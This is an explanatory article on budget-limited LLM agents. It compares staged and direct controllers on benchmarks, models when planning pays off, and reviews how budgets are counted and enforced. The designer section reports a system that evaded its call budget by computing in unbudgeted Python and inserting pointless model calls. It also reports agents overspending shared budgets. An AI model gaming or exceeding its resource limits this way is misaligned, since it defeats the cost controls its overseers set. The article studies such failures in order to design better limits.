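Dahal and colleagues end the regress after one meta level, so no further level decides how long the controller should think. The controller is told that a cycle uses four calls before any workers start, so it can allow for this when it decides how many workers to use or whether to stop. But the researchers chose the structure of this level in advance, and every cycle goes through all four stages even when the next step is obvious. The budget includes this planning, so the agent's score already reflects the resources it uses, as in bounded optimality.

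### Staged control against direct control

Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a direct-control agent, which has the same workers and allowance but chooses each action in a single call after reading the full history of the run. They tested both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The four benchmarks were 30 mathematical proofs, 120 visual puzzles, 507 long reasoning problems and the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program by reading its documentation and running the original. The largest allowance was 1,200 calls for ProgramBench and 100 for each of the others.

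With the largest allowances, staged control scored higher in all 12 comparisons, and its average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. Some of the differences were tiny. With GPT-5.5, the gain on the proofs was 1.3 points, less than half the marks for one problem. With smaller allowances, staged control sometimes did worse, for example on ProgramBench.

| Model | Allowance | Direct control | Staged control |
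|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 400 calls | 62.7% | 56.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1,200 calls | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 400 calls | Slightly above 64.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,200 calls | 63.7% | 71.5% |

The two agents had equal allowances but used different numbers of calls, because either could stop early. With GPT-5.5 and an allowance of 1,200, the staged agent scored 7.8 points higher than the direct-control agent but used about five times as many calls (at least 1,070 or so, compared with about 216). With Opus 4.8 and an allowance of 400, the staged agent scored 6.1 points lower. The direct-control agent used 376 calls in that case, so the staged agent can't have used many more.

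Making more calls was not enough by itself, though. With Opus 4.8, the direct-control agent roughly doubled its calls between the smallest and largest allowances, from 376 to 768, but gained only 2.6 points. The staged controller also seems to have been good at judging its workers' results. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 88 per cent of the time. Ranking by the workers' own confidence did so 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

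Calls also differ in length. The direct-control agent's history sometimes exceeded a million characters, while the staged controller's written account stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. A budget that counts every call equally may hide much of the computation that direct control uses. The shorter account could also explain part of the improvement, since models have trouble finding information in very long texts. Dahal and colleagues did not test removing individual stages, so their results support the design as a whole but don't show that it needs all four stages.

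More deliberation can also do harm. On chess problems, staged control did worse than direct control even with the largest allowance. After a first look at some of these runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that extra checking led the agent to abandon correct answers.

### When planning pays for itself

Let D(n) be the score an agent can expect from n calls of work that it chooses by a simple rule, and P(n) the score from n calls that it chooses by planning. If planning takes C calls from a budget of B, it is worthwhile when

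P(B − C) − D(B − C) > D(B) − D(B − C)

The left side is the gain from choosing the work better, and the right side is what the agent loses by doing C fewer calls of work. This comparison assumes that the simple rule uses no calls. If it uses K calls, D(B − K) replaces D(B).

Suppose D(n) is 60n/(n + 10) and P(n) is 80n/(n + 10). The first few calls then help most, and planning raises the score the agent can eventually reach. Suppose also that planning takes 40 per cent of the budget, as when four controller calls direct six workers.

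| Budget | Calls left for work | Gain from better choices | Loss from less work | Net effect of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 6.2 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 25 | 15 | 12.0 | 6.9 | +5.1 |
| 100 | 60 | 17.1 | 3.1 | +14.0 |

Planning uses calls that would have improved the score a lot if the budget is small, but hardly at all if it is large. A small budget also leaves little work for planning to improve. The break-even point depends on the curves. If planning only helped the agent reach the same final score sooner, its advantage would shrink again with very large budgets.

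An agent can reduce the share of its budget that goes to planning by starting more workers in each cycle. With a budget of 25 calls and one worker per cycle, a staged controller that uses four planning calls per cycle gets five calls of work, while a direct controller that uses one call per choice gets twelve. The staged controller could instead plan only once and start 21 workers, but it would have no calls left to act on what they found.

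If both controllers start w workers in each cycle and the value of the work is proportional to its amount, each worker call under staged control has to achieve (4 + w)/(1 + w) times as much as one under direct control to match it. This ratio is 2.5 with one worker and 1.27 with ten. On ProgramBench, a single worker can use dozens of calls, so the four controller calls should matter much less. If a worker used 40, the ratio would be only 1.07. The poor result with Opus 4.8 at 400 calls may therefore have other causes, such as extra calls to look up earlier work, or workers that spent their time testing before the program was complete.

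An agent can also check, before requesting advice, that it will have enough budget left to use it. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while searching for better programs and mathematical constructions. When progress stalls, the system can make a call that suggests new tactics, but only if the remaining budget covers the call and a reserve for testing the suggestions. For example, if the call uses 4 units of budget and testing uses 9, a system with 10 left should carry on without the call.

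They also prove that ignoring costs can be very wasteful. Suppose a system can search in ten directions that all bring equal progress, but one costs 1 per step and the others cost 10. If the system ignores costs when choosing, then for some arrangement of the costs it makes at most about a fifth of the possible progress, however it uses its record of past progress.

### What other budgets count

Planning doesn't have to involve long deliberation. In Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, an agent answers questions that require several searches by building a tree of partial attempts. After each step, the same language model acts as a critic and updates the attempt's score, which lies between 0.1 and 1. The agent then picks an attempt to continue at random, with a probability proportional to

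score^(1/r)

where r is the remaining share of its searches or its tokens, whichever is lower. If two attempts score 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the better one 67 per cent of the time with a full budget and 94 per cent of the time with a quarter left. This formula takes almost no computing. The critic takes more, and its tokens come out of the agent's budget.

With the model GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of five searches, the agent answered 33.8 per cent of questions exactly right. Making independent attempts and taking a majority vote reached only 33.4 per cent with 20 searches. Li and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately, with ten searches:

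| Version | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 26.8% |
| Tree, picking attempts at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with the critic | 30.9% |
| Tree with the critic and the budget formula | 38.8% |

The tree made results worse until the agent had a good way of choosing within it, and the critic's benefit then outweighed the budget it used. The budget leaves out failed searches and input tokens, the text the model reads. Li and colleagues estimate that the model reads ten times as much as it writes, but that searches still account for over 90 per cent of the cost, so the omission matters little here. It would matter more with an expensive model and cheap tools.

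Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limit only the number of web searches and page visits. They do not limit tokens, partly because an accurate token budget is hard to set in advance, which is consistent with the errors that Lin and colleagues found in agents' forecasts. Their simplest method adds a note after each tool result showing how many uses remain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard web-search questions and a limit of ten uses per tool, the note raised accuracy from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent, but also raised the average cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents.

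Liu and colleagues' full system, BATS, also plans its searches and checks its answers. A version that stops at the first answer to pass its check scored 18.7 per cent on the same questions, with a limit of 100 uses per tool. Accuracy fell to 17.0 per cent without planning, 15.4 per cent without checking and 14.6 per cent without either. Planning and checking therefore help when their tokens don't count towards the limit, but this test doesn't show whether they would be worth having fewer searches. When Liu and colleagues added up all the costs afterwards, the full system was still more accurate than repeated attempts with a majority vote, at a similar or lower cost.

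A limit enforced from outside doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. In Ye and Tan's framework, an ordinary program checks how much of the budget the agent has used after each action and enforces the limit. They tested this on 70 programming problems, where one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With limits, the agents used 90 per cent fewer tokens and solved 52.9 per cent of the problems instead of 60 per cent. This difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss. The limited agents also received budget notices and could revise their code at most three times instead of six, so the outside program doesn't account for all the savings.

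The table compares what the four systems count.

| System | Counts towards the limit | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dahal and colleagues | All controller and worker calls | Length of calls, time, commands that workers run |
| Li and colleagues | Output tokens and successful searches | Input tokens, failed searches |
| Liu and colleagues | Searches and page visits | All tokens, including those for planning and checking |
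| Ye and Tan | Tokens, calls, time and money | Tokens in a call that hasn't finished |

### Choices for a designer

A budget should count any resource the agent can use in place of one it already counts. Dahal and colleagues learned this when they tested a system that handles long tasks by writing Python code, which can call a language model on parts of the task. Only model calls counted, so the system could solve problems in Python without using its budget. When the researchers required every piece of code to include a model call, the system made pointless calls and still did the work in Python. They eventually blocked loops, arithmetic and most other ways of computing. Similarly, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives theoretical limits on an agent's reliability that hold only if the controller gets no free information about which answers are correct.

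The designer must also decide how often to check spending. Dahal and colleagues enforce the limit between cycles, so workers that have already started can finish. If 1,190 of 1,200 calls have been used and the controller starts two workers that use 40 calls each, the total reaches at least 1,270. In their tests, the staged agent used between about 89 and 101 per cent of the 1,200-call allowance, depending on the model. Checking after every call would reduce the overshoot, but stopping a coding agent halfway through an edit could leave a program that doesn't run. A single long call could also still exceed the limit. Ye and Tan's program can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, and one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program stopped it.

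To prevent this, the program can reserve the most budget a call could use, start the call, and then return what is left over. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes such a reservation from a check that enough budget remains, which sets nothing aside. The difference matters when several agents share a budget. Suppose 60 units remain and three agents each need 40. If all three check before any of them uses its 40, every check passes, and together they use 120.

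*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reported cases of agents overspending and reproduces this fault in an experiment. Agents that shared a budget without coordination exceeded it in all 30 runs, but no run exceeded it when the agents used a counter that only one of them could update at a time. However, Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call costs, so a $10 budget that could pay for 100 ten-cent calls can cover only about 20 at once if each reserves 50 cents. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the true cost but takes about one to two seconds per call. With some models, providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover, so even a large reservation can be too small.

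An agent also needs a reserve to finish its work. Li and colleagues' agent must answer once only 20 per cent of its tokens remain, unless it already has an answer. Ye and Tan suggest keeping back 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and unexpected costs. But a percentage of a small budget can be too little. Ten per cent of a 25-call allowance is two and a half calls, and Dahal and colleagues' controller needs at least four to go through its stages and submit an answer. It is safer to work out how much the agent needs to finish and reserve at least that much.

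Finally, the designer has to decide who may raise the limit. Dahal and colleagues instruct their controller to continue when in doubt, because more refinement is usually safer than stopping too early while budget remains. That is reasonable under a fixed limit, but if the controller could raise its own limit, it might never stop. In Ye and Tan's framework, an agent can pass on part of its budget to other agents but can't give them more than it has. *Agent libOS* similarly counts what a process uses against that process and every process above it. An agent that needs more must therefore get it from the budget above, and the top-level agent must get it from a person. Considering each request takes that person's time, so it may be better to set the terms in advance, for example by allowing one extension of 20 per cent if tests show the work is still improving.
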